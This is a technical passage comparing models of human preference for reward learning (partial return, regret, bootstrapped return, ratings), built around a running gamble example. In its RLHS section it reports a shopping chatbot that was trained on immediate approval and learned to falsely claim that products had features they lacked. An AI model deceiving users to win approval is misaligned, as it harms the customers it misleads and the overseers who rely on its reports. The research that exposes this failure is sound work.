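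In the even-odds gamble, one such question is enough. A trainer choosing between a certain 0 and an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10 takes the gamble, but refuses it if the win is only 9. The system can also measure the relative sizes of the win and the loss by varying the odds until the trainer is indifferent. In the running gamble, this happens when 5p = 10(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning, so p is two-thirds. From this the system can infer that a loss matters twice as much as a win. A trainer who counts the loss as only −7 would be indifferent at about 58%, and the system would correctly learn that this person wants to gamble at 60%. If the trainer answers consistently, seven questions that each halve the remaining range would locate the indifference point to within one percentage point.

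Knox and colleagues point out that this changes the learning problem, because each training sample compares two distributions instead of two clips. A researcher could present these distributions to the trainer by stating the odds, which requires knowing them. Another option is to show many runs of the same action from the same state, which requires a way to return to that state and takes more of the trainer's time. Stating the odds before anything happens prevents the result from influencing the trainer's answer. The theorem still assumes that the trainer ranks lotteries by expected return, which people may not do.

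Another possibility is to keep showing single results but ask how much better one is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tried this with language models in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. A language model's reward function has to weigh improvements on different prompts against each other, much as judging a gamble means weighing wins against losses. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only better-or-worse answers can always find the most preferred model. For example, correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice might both win nearly 100% of comparisons, although the second matters far more. Repeating comparisons would not reveal the difference, and real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair.

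Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. The distribution of amounts was more peaked and had thinner tails than the Bradley-Terry formula implies, which is further evidence against relying on the exact form of the errors. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This test favoured the first model because it had trained on the same kind of answer it had to predict.

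The experiment involved no gambles, but the same method would help with one. If a trainer valued a win at 5 and a loss at −10 relative to safety, the trainer's answers for the risky action would average −1. Fitting a reward function to those answers by least squares would give the correct value, even if the function depended only on the state and action.

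## The regret model: scoring decisions instead of results

Asking trainers about whole gambles, or about the size of a gap, changes their task. Knox and colleagues kept the ordinary comparison of two segments and instead changed the score in the preference model. They assume that a trainer judges each segment by its regret, the expected reward lost through its decisions, and usually picks the one with less regret. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream preference models.

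### Regret without chance

In a deterministic task, a vehicle's prospects can get worse only because of its decisions. The regret of a single step is the value of the state before the action minus what the action led to:

regret_d = V*(s) − [ r + V*(s′) ]

The d stands for deterministic. Over a whole segment, the values of the intermediate states cancel:

regret_d(σ) = V*(start state) − [ partial return + V*(end state) ]

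In the talk slides *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox describes V*(start state) as the best possible return from the start, and the bracketed term as the best return still possible from the start once the segment has happened. In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed participants the difference between these two returns as an "opportunity cost", the least money the vehicle could have lost by not taking the best route.

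Suppose a vehicle loses 1 per move and is five moves from its goal, so its state is worth −5. In one clip it makes two moves towards the goal. It loses 2 and has three moves left, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another clip it makes two moves away from the goal. It again loses 2 but has seven moves left, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, which counts the two wasted moves and the two needed to undo them. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that the trainer is equally likely to prefer either one.

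### Removing the luck term

This formula fails when results depend on chance. In the running gamble, where the starting state is worth 0, a clip in which the risky action wins has a regret of 0 − 5 = −5, which makes the wrong decision look better than the best one. The right decision can also look bad. If the loss were 4 instead of 10, the risky action would be the best choice, worth 1.4. A clip in which it lost would still have a regret of 1.4 + 4 = 5.4, compared with 1.4 for the safe action.

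Knox and colleagues correct the formula by adding the luck term from each step, which is the amount by which the result beat the action's own average:

regret = [ V*(s) − (r + V*(s′)) ] + [ (r + V*(s′)) − Q*(s, a) ] = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

The result, r + V*(s′), is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels. In the running example of the gamble, the luck terms are 6 and −9, so the regret of the risky action is −5 + 6 = 1 after a win and 10 − 9 = 1 after a loss. The regret of a segment is the sum of V* − Q* over its steps, which is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise.

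The preference formula has the same logistic form as before:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)]))

The second segment's regret comes first in the bracket because less regret is better. A trainer who follows this formula prefers the safe clip to a risky one 73.1% of the time, whether the gamble won or lost. Under the partial return model, a trainer would prefer the safe clip to a winning risky clip only 0.7% of the time.

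With regret labels, the risky clip is therefore preferred in 26.9% of its comparisons with the safe one, no matter how many of the risky clips end in a win. Since ln(0.269 / 0.731) = −1, even a fitted score that depended only on the state and action would put the risky action exactly 1 below the safe one. The same kind of score, fitted to partial return labels, put the risky action 0.39 above the safe one.

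This accuracy takes more computation. Software needs V* and Q* to calculate regret under each candidate reward function, which seems to mean solving the whole task again at every update. Knox calls this the main downside of the model. Knox and colleagues avoid most of the work with successor features, which are the expected totals of each kind of event under a policy. In the gamble, a policy that takes the risk averages 0.6 wins and 0.4 losses. The software can record those totals once and multiply them by any candidate rewards to get the policy's value. It does this for a collection of policies and uses the highest value as an estimate of V*.

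For a delivery task on a grid, the collection came from 70 randomly generated reward functions. Learning was slower than with partial return, and the loss was so unstable that the researchers kept the reward function with the lowest loss instead of the last one. The method also needs a list of features whose weighted sum gives the reward, and that list may be hard to write for a complex task.

### Change in expected return

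The uncorrected formula is still useful. Knox and colleagues remark that it seems to suit trainers who judge by the results they see, since it leaves good and bad luck in the score. Reversing its sign, so that higher is better, gives the change in expected return, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat as a separate preference model.

The three possible clips of the running gamble have these scores:

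| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky, won | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Risky, lost | −10 | −10 | 1 |

A trainer prefers higher numbers in the first two columns and lower numbers in the last. Partial return and change in expected return are equal here because the starting and final states both have value 0. The final state's value is 0 because nothing happens after the gamble. The two measures also rank two clips the same way whenever both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

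They can disagree when a clip ends before the consequences occur. Knox and colleagues give an example with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts out in danger and escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5, that the first car can no longer stop, and that the second car had no better option than the scrape. The example involves no chance.

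The first car has a partial return of 0 because it hasn't hit anything yet. The value of its state has fallen from 0 to −100, so its change in expected return is −100 and its regret is 100. The second car has a partial return of −5, but the value of its state has risen from −5 to 0, so its change in expected return and its regret are both 0. Under the partial return model, a trainer has a 99.3% chance of preferring the car that is about to crash. Under the other two models, the trainer is more likely to prefer the car that escaped.

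All three scores differ if the gamble's payment is delayed. Suppose each clip ends after the wheel stops but before any money changes hands. The partial return is then 0 for all three clips. The change in expected return is still 0, 5 and −10, because the expected return from the end state already includes the money to come, and regret is still 0, 1 and 1. Many tasks delay their rewards, such as chess, where the reward comes only at the end of the game. Partial return therefore cannot distinguish a blunder from a strong move in the middle of a game.

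*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for regret partly on the grounds that people seem to judge unfinished behaviour by imagining where it will lead. That is a good reason to include the value of the end state, but the change in expected return also includes that value. Evidence that people look ahead therefore doesn't show that they ignore luck. To test whether they do, researchers need clips in which the better decision had the worse result, like a pair of paths that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drew for their task with random tunnels.

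### The identifiability theorem

Knox and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that the regret model, unlike the partial return model, is identifiable in every task. The theorem covers any trainer who prefers the segment with less regret more than half the time and chooses each segment equally often when their regret is equal. Both the logistic formula and a trainer who never makes a mistake meet this condition.

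The proof assumes unlimited labels on every possible pair of segments of some fixed length. A reward function that minimises the loss must then predict the trainer's preference probabilities exactly. In each pair, the segment preferred more than half the time has less regret, so these probabilities rank all the segments by regret. The fitted reward function therefore gives the same ranking as the true one.

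Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every decision in the segment was a best one. The top-ranked segments are therefore exactly the optimal ones. Every best action appears in at least one of them, since a segment can begin with that action and continue with other best actions, and no inferior action appears in any. The top-ranked segments therefore determine which actions are best in each state. Because the fitted and true functions have the same top-ranked segments, they also have the same optimal policies. This argument doesn't work for partial return, which has no fixed maximum that marks a segment as optimal.

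The proof holds however often the trainer makes mistakes, so the regret model does not share the partial return model's weakness of relying on rare errors. It also resolves the ambiguity about adding a constant to the reward. Adding 2 to a reward of −1 per step makes reaching the goal a mistake, which changes the regret of each segment and therefore the labels. The theorem holds even if nobody knows how heavily the trainer discounts later rewards, because regret includes an action's future value even in a one-step clip.

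The even-odds gamble, in which the system had to tell a win of 11 from a win of 9, shows how much data labeling by regret could save. A trainer who followed the logistic regret formula would choose the gamble 62% of the time if the win were 11 and 38% of the time if it were 9. About 16 comparisons would put those rates two standard errors apart, whereas the partial return model needed tens of thousands of comparisons with the safe clip. Labeling by regret takes fewer comparisons because the trainer weighs the wins against the losses before answering, so the algorithm doesn't have to average over outcomes itself.

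The theorem's assumptions are demanding, and no real dataset could satisfy the first. On the 10 × 10 grid that Knox and colleagues used with human trainers, the possible three-step segments form nearly 30 million pairs, but the researchers had only 1,812 usable human preferences. The reward function therefore has to generalise from the labelled pairs, and the theorem does not cover how well it will generalise.

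The trainer also has to recognise optimal decisions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that trainers with little expertise will be less able to do this. A beginner can see who won a chess game but may not know which move won it. In a task with chance, the trainer also needs to know the odds, and a mistaken belief about them would produce a mistaken label. *SP3O* warns that the regret model's assumptions might not hold in more complicated environments. It proposes a score between partial return and regret, on the grounds that people can often see where a clip is heading without knowing the best possible continuation.

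The regret model assumes that trainers who know the best decision also base their answers on it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that training or interface design can influence which they choose. Their theorem shows what the system could learn from people who judge decisions, which is a reason to want such labels but not evidence that people provide them.

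### What regret leaves out

The regret model removes luck from the score. A trainer who followed it would be indifferent between a clip in which the gamble gained 5 and one in which it lost 10, because the decision was the same. That is correct for judging decisions, but the trainer's answers then give no evidence that winning is better than losing, which the system may need to learn.

Suppose the system has unlimited logistic regret labels for the running gamble. They reveal that the risky action is worth 1 less than the safe one, so the rewards must satisfy

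0.6 × (reward for winning) + 0.4 × (reward for losing) = −1

The true rewards of 5 and −10 fit this equation, but so do −1 and −1, or 0 and −2.5. All of them make the safe action the best choice, which is all identifiability requires. But if the odds changed and the gamble won 70% of the time, it would be worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5, and the system should take it. A system that had learned −1 for both results would still choose the safe action.

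Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both partial return labels and regret labels. In their lottery example, partial return labels show that winning is better than losing, regret labels show that buying the ticket was a bad idea, and the two together are more informative than either alone. They propose this for future research and did not test it.

In the gamble, the combination helps but may not be enough. If error-free labels about results show that winning is better than safety and losing is worse, they rule out rewards of −1 for both winning and losing. They don't rule out other pairs that satisfy the equation, such as 1 for winning and −4 for losing, which would still make the system refuse the gamble at 70% odds. Regret labels from a second gamble with the same prizes and 70% odds would determine the rewards. They would show an advantage of 0.5, and only rewards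 of 5 for winning and −10 for losing fit both gambles.

Labels based on results would also have to be kept separate from labels based on decisions. Suppose three-quarters of the trainers judged results, the rest judged decisions, and the software pooled their answers to fit a reward that depended only on the state and action. The risky action would win about 51% of its comparisons with the safe one, so the system would learn to choose the risky action.

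### What decisions under uncertainty reveal

The value of a second set of odds has a parallel in research on people's own decisions. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) argue that uncertain decisions reveal preferences better than obvious ones. For example, suppose a traveller might have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test comes back negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, so we can't learn from that decision how anyone weighs personal freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people may disagree about quarantine, and we can learn from their decisions how they make that trade-off.

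The analysis covers yes-or-no decisions in which the only unknown is how bad one possible mistake is relative to the other. For instance, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The loss is c for treating a patient who isn't having one and 1 − c for failing to treat a patient who is. The doctor minimises the expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. An observer who knows the probability in each case can estimate c from the probability at which the doctor switches from not treating to treating.

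Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer can find c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after this many decisions:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

Here p_c measures how often cases fall near the doctor's threshold. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c would be 1, and 74 decisions would be enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If every case were certain, p_c would be zero. Any value of c would then lead to the same decisions, and the paper proves that no algorithm could reliably recover c.

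The choice between the safe and risky actions has the same structure. Taking a losing gamble reduces reward by 10 and passing up a winning one reduces it by 5, so c is 10 / (10 + 5), or two-thirds, the same break-even point as before. A trainer who labels by regret switches preference at that point, so the labels contain the information Laidlaw and Russell's method needs. Labels based on results have no threshold, because they rank the three clips in the same order whatever the odds.

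This supports judging decisions, provided the odds vary between gambles. If every gamble wins 60% of the time, a refusal shows only that the person's threshold is higher than 60%. A dataset of regret labels would need gambles with chances of winning both above and below two-thirds, preferably close to it.

The support is weaker for tasks with many steps, because Laidlaw and Russell study single decisions and only hope their findings will carry over to sequences. They also assume that the observer knows the odds and that people minimise expected cost, which they acknowledge people may not do. But they allow for one kind of error that the regret theorem does not. A doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate will make some poor decisions, but the same number of decisions can still reveal c if the observer knows which information the doctor used. Otherwise, it may take many more.

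The biggest difference is what people know when they answer. Laidlaw and Russell's doctor decides before finding out whether the patient is having a heart attack. A trainer usually judges someone else's decision after seeing how it turned out. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments let the result affect their ratings even when they knew the odds. Pausing the clip before the result and asking whether the system should take the gamble would bring the trainer much closer to the doctor's position.

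## When judging by outcomes is the better choice

A trainer can judge whether a gamble was a good decision only if they know the odds, and many trainers won't know them. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider this the main weakness of the regret model, which scores a segment by the expected reward its decisions gave up. People build AI systems partly to make decisions they make badly themselves, so a method that relies on the trainer knowing the best decision may fail where it would be most useful. Their alternative lets trainers judge what happened and has the system work out the odds.

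### Bootstrapped return

Marklund and Van Roy score a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the trainer's own estimate of the reward still to come:

bootstrapped return(σ) = Σr(σ) + V(end state)

V has no star because it is the value the trainer expects, which need not be the optimal value. The trainer may be wrong about both how the environment works and what the system will do next. As before, the difference between two segments' scores goes through the logistic function. If V equals V* and both segments start in the same state, the bootstrapped return ranks them the same way as the change in expected return. Both ways of scoring count good and bad luck within the segment.

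In one example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a small cost. One clip shows a single step to the left edge, and the other shows two steps closer to the treasure. A trainer who wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers the step to the left. If the software models preferences as based on regret and treats the trainer as knowing the layout, only a large reward at the left edge can explain this preference. If it models them as based on bootstrapped return, a high V at the left edge can explain the preference, and the reward stays with the treasure.

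### What the alignment theorem proves

The theorem assumes two axioms about lotteries over endless runs of behaviour. The first is that there is some reward function for which the trainer prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected reward in the long run.

The other axiom connects these lotteries to short segments. It assumes that the trainer has a fixed model of the future, made up of a policy and a set of transition probabilities. Each segment then corresponds to a lottery that starts with the segment and continues according to the model, and the trainer prefers one segment to another exactly when they would prefer its lottery. The model can be wrong, but it must settle into the same long-run pattern whichever segment comes first. This excludes a trainer who expects one segment to lead to permanent ruin and another to permanent wealth.

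Under these axioms, some pair of functions r and V reproduces all of the trainer's preferences between segments. In any such pair, r ranks the lotteries over endless runs as the trainer would. The system can therefore discard V, along with the trainer's mistakes about the future, and combine r with the true transition probabilities.

The proof compares segments that end in the same state, so that V cancels. It finds the sizes of rewards by using long segments in place of lotteries. Suppose a trainer is indifferent between a long segment that repeats one middling step and a segment made up of 70% best steps and 30% worst steps. The middling step's reward must then lie 70% of the way from the worst reward to the best. The proof allows any sequence of states and actions, including those the environment could never produce. Knox and colleagues proved that the sizes can be impossible to recover,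 but the gamble in their proof can happen only once, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Marklund and Van Roy also ran a simulation with two trainers on a 5 × 5 grid. Both wanted the robot to go to the top right corner and stay there, but one wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around, so that trainer placed a high value on every corner. The software recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the trainer's value estimates were larger, and faster when both clips ended in the same state. The task contained no gamble, so the simulation covers mistaken beliefs about which moves are possible but doesn't show how the method handles misleading luck.

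### A trainer with the wrong odds

Suppose the trainer in the running gamble, which gains 5 or loses 10, believes the chance of winning is 0.8 when it is actually 0.6. The trainer then values the risky action at 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 and thinks the safe action gives up 2. If this trainer labels by regret, they prefer the risky clip to the safe one 88% of the time, whether the risky clip shows a win or a loss. The system learns to take the gamble, which loses 1 on average.

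The system makes this mistake even if it knows the true odds. When it fits the regret model with a winning chance of 0.6, it looks for rewards that satisfy

0.6 × (reward for winning) + 0.4 × (reward for losing) = 2

Rewards of 10 for winning and −10 for losing fit the labels perfectly and make the gamble worth taking. Marklund and Van Roy show that this is a general problem. Fitting the regret model to such labels produces a policy that is optimal according to the trainer's beliefs rather than the facts.

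Labeling results avoids the error because the trainer's opinion about the odds doesn't affect the score once the wheel has stopped. The three clips have bootstrapped returns of 5, 0 and −10. From the labels, the system can learn that winning is good and losing is bad. If it can also learn the sizes of the win and the loss, it can supply the odds of 0.6 itself, calculate that the gamble is worth −1 and choose the safe action.

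The system therefore acts on the trainer's estimate of the odds if it learns from regret labels, and on its own if it learns from labels on results. This difference can also make regret labels the better choice. Suppose the system has tried the gamble ten times and won seven. It estimates the odds of winning at 0.7, values the gamble at 0.5 and takes it. Regret labels from a trainer who knew the true odds would have prevented this, even if the software used 0.7 when fitting them, because it would then have looked for rewards that make the gamble worth −1 at 70% odds.

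Marklund and Van Roy work out which combinations of labels and software recover the trainer's goals, given unlimited data. For regret labels, they assume the software has the true transition probabilities. "No" means the method can fail, not that it always does.

| How the trainer judges | Software assumes partial return | Software assumes regret | Software assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
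| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, with any beliefs | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the most robust assumption, but its advantage depends on trainers judging by results. No software in the table can correct regret labels from a trainer who has the odds wrong.

### What labels on results require

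The reward function must distinguish a win from a loss. If it depends only on the starting state and the action, labels on results favour the gamble, as they did under the partial return model. Marklund and Van Roy's reward function takes a state and an action, so the win must be a separate state and the clip must continue until the payment. If the clip ends after the wheel stops but before the payment, the software can attribute the trainer's whole preference to V and learn nothing about the reward.

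The software also needs to include V. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies trainers who judge by bootstrapped return while the software assumes they judge by partial return. It proves that if each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the software learns V as if it were the reward. In the gamble, if a clip ended with the wheel still spinning, the software would learn the trainer's mistaken estimate of 2 as a reward for placing the bet.

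Confusing value with reward can harm performance even when the trainer's estimates are correct. Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. The system waits in the first until it manages to leave, passes through a second with a reward of -1, collects a prize in the third and returns to the first. Suppose the prize is 100 and each attempt to leave succeeds 1% of the time. A cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the software then assigns the second state a reward of 5 because it leads to the prize. Staying there appears to earn 5 per step, while the cycle appears to earn only about 1.03. The system therefore stays in the second state forever and loses 1 per step, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of value and reward causes this failure if the prize is large enough and the wait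 long enough.

The learner must also be able to infer from labels on results how much better or worse one result is than another. If the gamble can be repeated within a clip, two wins and a loss add up to 0, the same as three safe actions. A trainer who rates those clips equally good shows that a loss counts twice as much as a win, without having to judge the odds. If the gamble can run only once, the learner has to infer the sizes from how often the trainer makes mistakes or ask a different kind of question.

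Finally, the system needs a good estimate of the odds. It would take about 216 trials to separate the gamble's true odds of 60% from the break-even point of two-thirds by two standard errors. That many trials are easy to run in a video game, but unacceptable if losing means hitting a pedestrian.

### Judging after simulated consequences

Trainers may also have the wrong odds because the system misinformed them. A chatbot rewarded for immediate approval could learn to tell people that the gamble wins 80% of the time. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with hindsight feedback, in which the trainer sees a simulation of what followed the advice before judging the advice. The simulator does not rely on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by exaggerating.

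The main test simulated an online shop. A large language model played a customer who needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could see three options but not their features. The shop's chatbot could see the features, though the list sometimes left one unspecified. The customer talked to chatbots from two shops, made its buying decisions and said which shop's service it preferred. With immediate feedback, it gave this preference right after deciding. With "partial hindsight", it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement, and with "oracle hindsight", it first received all the information. Each training set contained 10,000 of these comparisons.

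Liang and colleagues scored the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For buying a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid. In one experiment, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training with partial hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the utility to 0.18. When a much smaller model simulated the outcomes, the utility was still 0.12.

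The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

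| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from products returned | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same, so customers could not tell which chatbot had misled them until they saw the result. "Regret" here means wanting to undo a purchase, not the expected reward lost through a decision. The participants tested the finished chatbots and did not supply the training labels. In a separate check, the majority choice of 30 people matched the simulated customer's preferred shop in all ten scenarios.

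Partial hindsight leaves out what would have happened with the other options. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended one for $950 and did not mention a $770 model that also had them. The dishwasher the customer bought had adjustable racks, so the simulated outcome did not reveal the omission.

### One simulated outcome or many

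In the shop, the product's features determined the result of each purchase, so one simulated outcome was enough. With a gamble, a single simulated outcome depends partly on luck. Liang and colleagues define the value of advice as an average over possible futures, but their published procedure simulates one future before each request for feedback and averages only through repeated sampling during training.

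Judging by outcomes works if the feedback is a number on the right scale, because the scores average to the gamble's true value. But the experiments used comparisons, and the reward model scored the chatbot's reply without access to the outcome. If a chatbot recommended the gamble in the running example, trainers who saw one simulated result would prefer that advice to safe advice 60% of the time, so the reward model would learn to favour it.

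Showing several outcomes together reduces the problem. A trainer who saw two results of the gamble and added them up would favour it only if both were wins, which happens 36% of the time. When losses are rare, the trainer needs to see many more outcomes. For example, a gamble with a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 200 is worth about −1, but a trainer would need to see 69 outcomes to have a better than even chance of seeing a loss. The simulator could instead summarise thousands of outcomes as percentages, which would amount to asking the trainer about the whole lottery.

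Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight labels approach a judgement of the full consequences as the simulation runs further into the future. Running it for longer does not, however, remove the luck in any one simulated future.

### Whose odds to trust

Supporters of regret can reply that trainers can learn how the task works. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the rules of a driving task on practice maps before collecting any labels. But teaching takes effort and doesn't always work. In one experiment on a map without chance, they discarded data from 33 of 60 participants for failing comprehension or attention checks. Teaching people the odds also requires somebody who knows them, and then the system could use them directly.

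*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) also defends the regret model on the grounds that it can account for preferences based on outcomes, whereas the partial return model always assumes that preferences are based on outcomes. This defence holds only in deterministic tasks, because the regret model can't account for a trainer preferring a winning gamble to a losing one.

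A stronger reply is that labels on results can require far more data. About 16 regret labels were enough to tell a win of 11 from a win of 9, while Marklund and Van Roy's software needed about 15,000 comparisons on a grid of only 25 squares. The two figures come from different tasks, however.

The bootstrapped return model also assumes that the trainer's beliefs stay fixed while they watch. A trainer who sees a win and concludes that the odds must be good breaks this assumption, because their estimate of the future depends on the whole clip, not just its last state. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to trainers who update their beliefs. They tested bootstrapped return only with simulated trainers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left it to future work, so neither paper shows whether people judge clips this way.

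Labels on outcomes are better when trainers can recognise a good outcome but don't know what causes it, and when the system can learn the odds safely. For example, a patient can say how unpleasant a side effect was without knowing how often a drug causes it, and clinical trials can provide that rate. Outcome labels are also more useful if the odds may change, because the system can combine the same rewards with new probabilities.

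Regret labels are preferable when trainers' estimates of the odds are better than the system's, when clips end before the result, or when labels are scarce. Suppose an action causes a disaster once in 10,000 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that no disaster has happened, in which case all the labels based on results would be favourable. A trainer who knows the danger can mark the action as bad before the first disaster.

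## Ratings and live scores: averaging luck away, and when that fails

Unlike a comparison, a score can show how good a result was, so software that learns from scores can average good luck against bad. The simplest method is least squares. If each clip shows one action and the trainer gives clip i the score yᵢ, the software chooses the r̂ that minimises

loss(r̂) = Σ [ yᵢ − r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]²

For longer clips, the predicted rewards are summed before the squared error is computed. When many clips show the same action in the same state, r̂ has to be the same for all of them, and the squared error is smallest when r̂ equals their average score. In the running gamble, scores of 5 for a win and −10 for a loss average to the true value of −1, because wins and losses appear among the clips in proportion to their probabilities.

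The trainer can use any scale on which equal differences in reward get equal differences in score. A trainer who starts at 50 and adds two points per unit of reward would score a win 60, safety 50 and a loss 30. The risky action then averages 48, two points below safety.

Averaging needs many attempts to work. The chance that the first three risky attempts all win is 0.6³ = 0.216, and if they do, r̂ would value the gamble at 5. After ten attempts, the average is still above zero 38% of the time. A reliable answer takes about 216 attempts, as many as the system would need to learn the odds itself.

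### A five-point scale

A scale with a top and a bottom can spoil the average however many attempts there are. Suppose the trainer rates clips from 1 to 5 and gives a win 5 and a loss 1. Nothing happens in the safe clip, so it gets the middle rating of 3. The risky action averages

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

and looks better than the safe one. About 96 ratings of the gamble would put this wrong conclusion two standard errors clear of chance, and further ratings would only make it firmer.

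The trainer rates safety too low. On a scale that ran evenly from −10 to 5, a result of 0 would be two-thirds of the way up, at about 3.7, which is above the gamble's 3.4. Placing safety in the middle gives losing 10 and winning 5 equal weight. If the loss were 1,000, the trainer could still rate it no lower than 1, and the gamble's average would still be 3.4.

Giving the reward function the result as an input doesn't help here. It would learn 5 for a win, 3 for the safe option and 1 for a loss, and reinforcement learning would again average the rewards for winning and losing to 3.4.

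With only two ratings, "bad" and "good", the ranking of the two actions depends on how the trainer rates the safe one. If the trainer calls it good, it ranks above the gamble, which is good only 60% of the time. If the trainer calls it bad, it ranks below the gamble.

### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White and colleagues use a cross-entropy loss over rating classes instead of least squares. If R is a clip's rescaled predicted return and class i runs from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁, the probability that the trainer chooses class i is proportional to

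exp(−k (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

The exponent is positive only when R lies inside the range, and it is largest at the midpoint. The constant k sets how consistent the trainer is.

This loss also averages the ratings, at least when the boundaries stay fixed and evenly spaced. At the best fit, where the loss's derivative is zero, the average predicted class equals the average observed class. A reward function that doesn't take the result as input would therefore assign 3.4 to the gamble and 3 to safety, as with least squares. In White and colleagues' full method, the boundaries move during training, so the fitted values also depend on what else the trainer has rated.

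The main human test had 20 participants, each training a simulated robot for 30 minutes with ratings and 30 minutes with comparisons, in random order. The ratings had only two classes. Seven people taught a cheetah to run, seven taught a swimmer, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. On the first two tasks, which had a built-in reward for checking results, ratings did about as well as comparisons or better. Participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons, and they found comparing more demanding. At that rating speed, one person could rate 216 attempts at the gamble in about 15 minutes.

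Adding classes gave mixed results. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated the cheetah using two to eight classes, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. With simulated ratings, more classes helped a walking robot but hurt a four-legged one.

*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a good policy should stay further from low-rated samples than from high-rated ones. If bad luck caused a low rating, this could push the policy away from a good decision, so the method needs ratings based on more than one run.

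### R4

In January 2026, Kharyal and colleagues proposed R4, short for Ranked Return Regression for RL. It draws one clip from each rating class, sums the predicted rewards in each clip and ranks the clips by their totals. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its class, with both numbered from 0. If three clips from classes 1, 2 and 0 have predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. A smooth version of ranking lets the software adjust r̂ gradually to reduce the loss.

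Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with error-free ratings, the loss is lowest for exactly the reward functions that put the classes in the right order. No other loss could narrow this set without further assumptions. This set is still too wide for the gamble, as it was for the partial return model with an error-free trainer. Changing the reward for losing from −10 to −1 keeps the three clips in the same order but makes the gamble worth taking.

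If r̂'s input doesn't include the result, the ratings look noisy, because the same action is sometimes in the top class and sometimes in the bottom one. Kharyal and colleagues analyse noisy ratings in an appendix and find that the loss is lowest when a clip's predicted rank matches its average rating. That would again rank the gamble higher. But their analysis leaves out how R4 draws its clips. In the running gamble example, with no other clips in the dataset, every draw would contain one win, one safe clip and one loss, however often the gamble wins. The loss is then about 0.67 if r̂ rates the two actions equally and 1.17 if it rates either clearly higher. R4 would therefore train r̂ to rate them equally whether the gamble won 99% of the time or 1%.

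Kharyal and colleagues first compared R4 with White and colleagues' method on three simulated robot tasks, using a fixed set of rated clips. R4 learned faster or reached a higher final return on all three. They then ran six simulated tasks in which feedback arrived during training, and added three methods that learn from comparisons. R4 learned significantly faster than all the others on three tasks and reached significantly higher returns on four. Every method received the same number of labels, although a comparison requires a person to watch two clips and a rating only one. The labels came from the tasks' built-in rewards.

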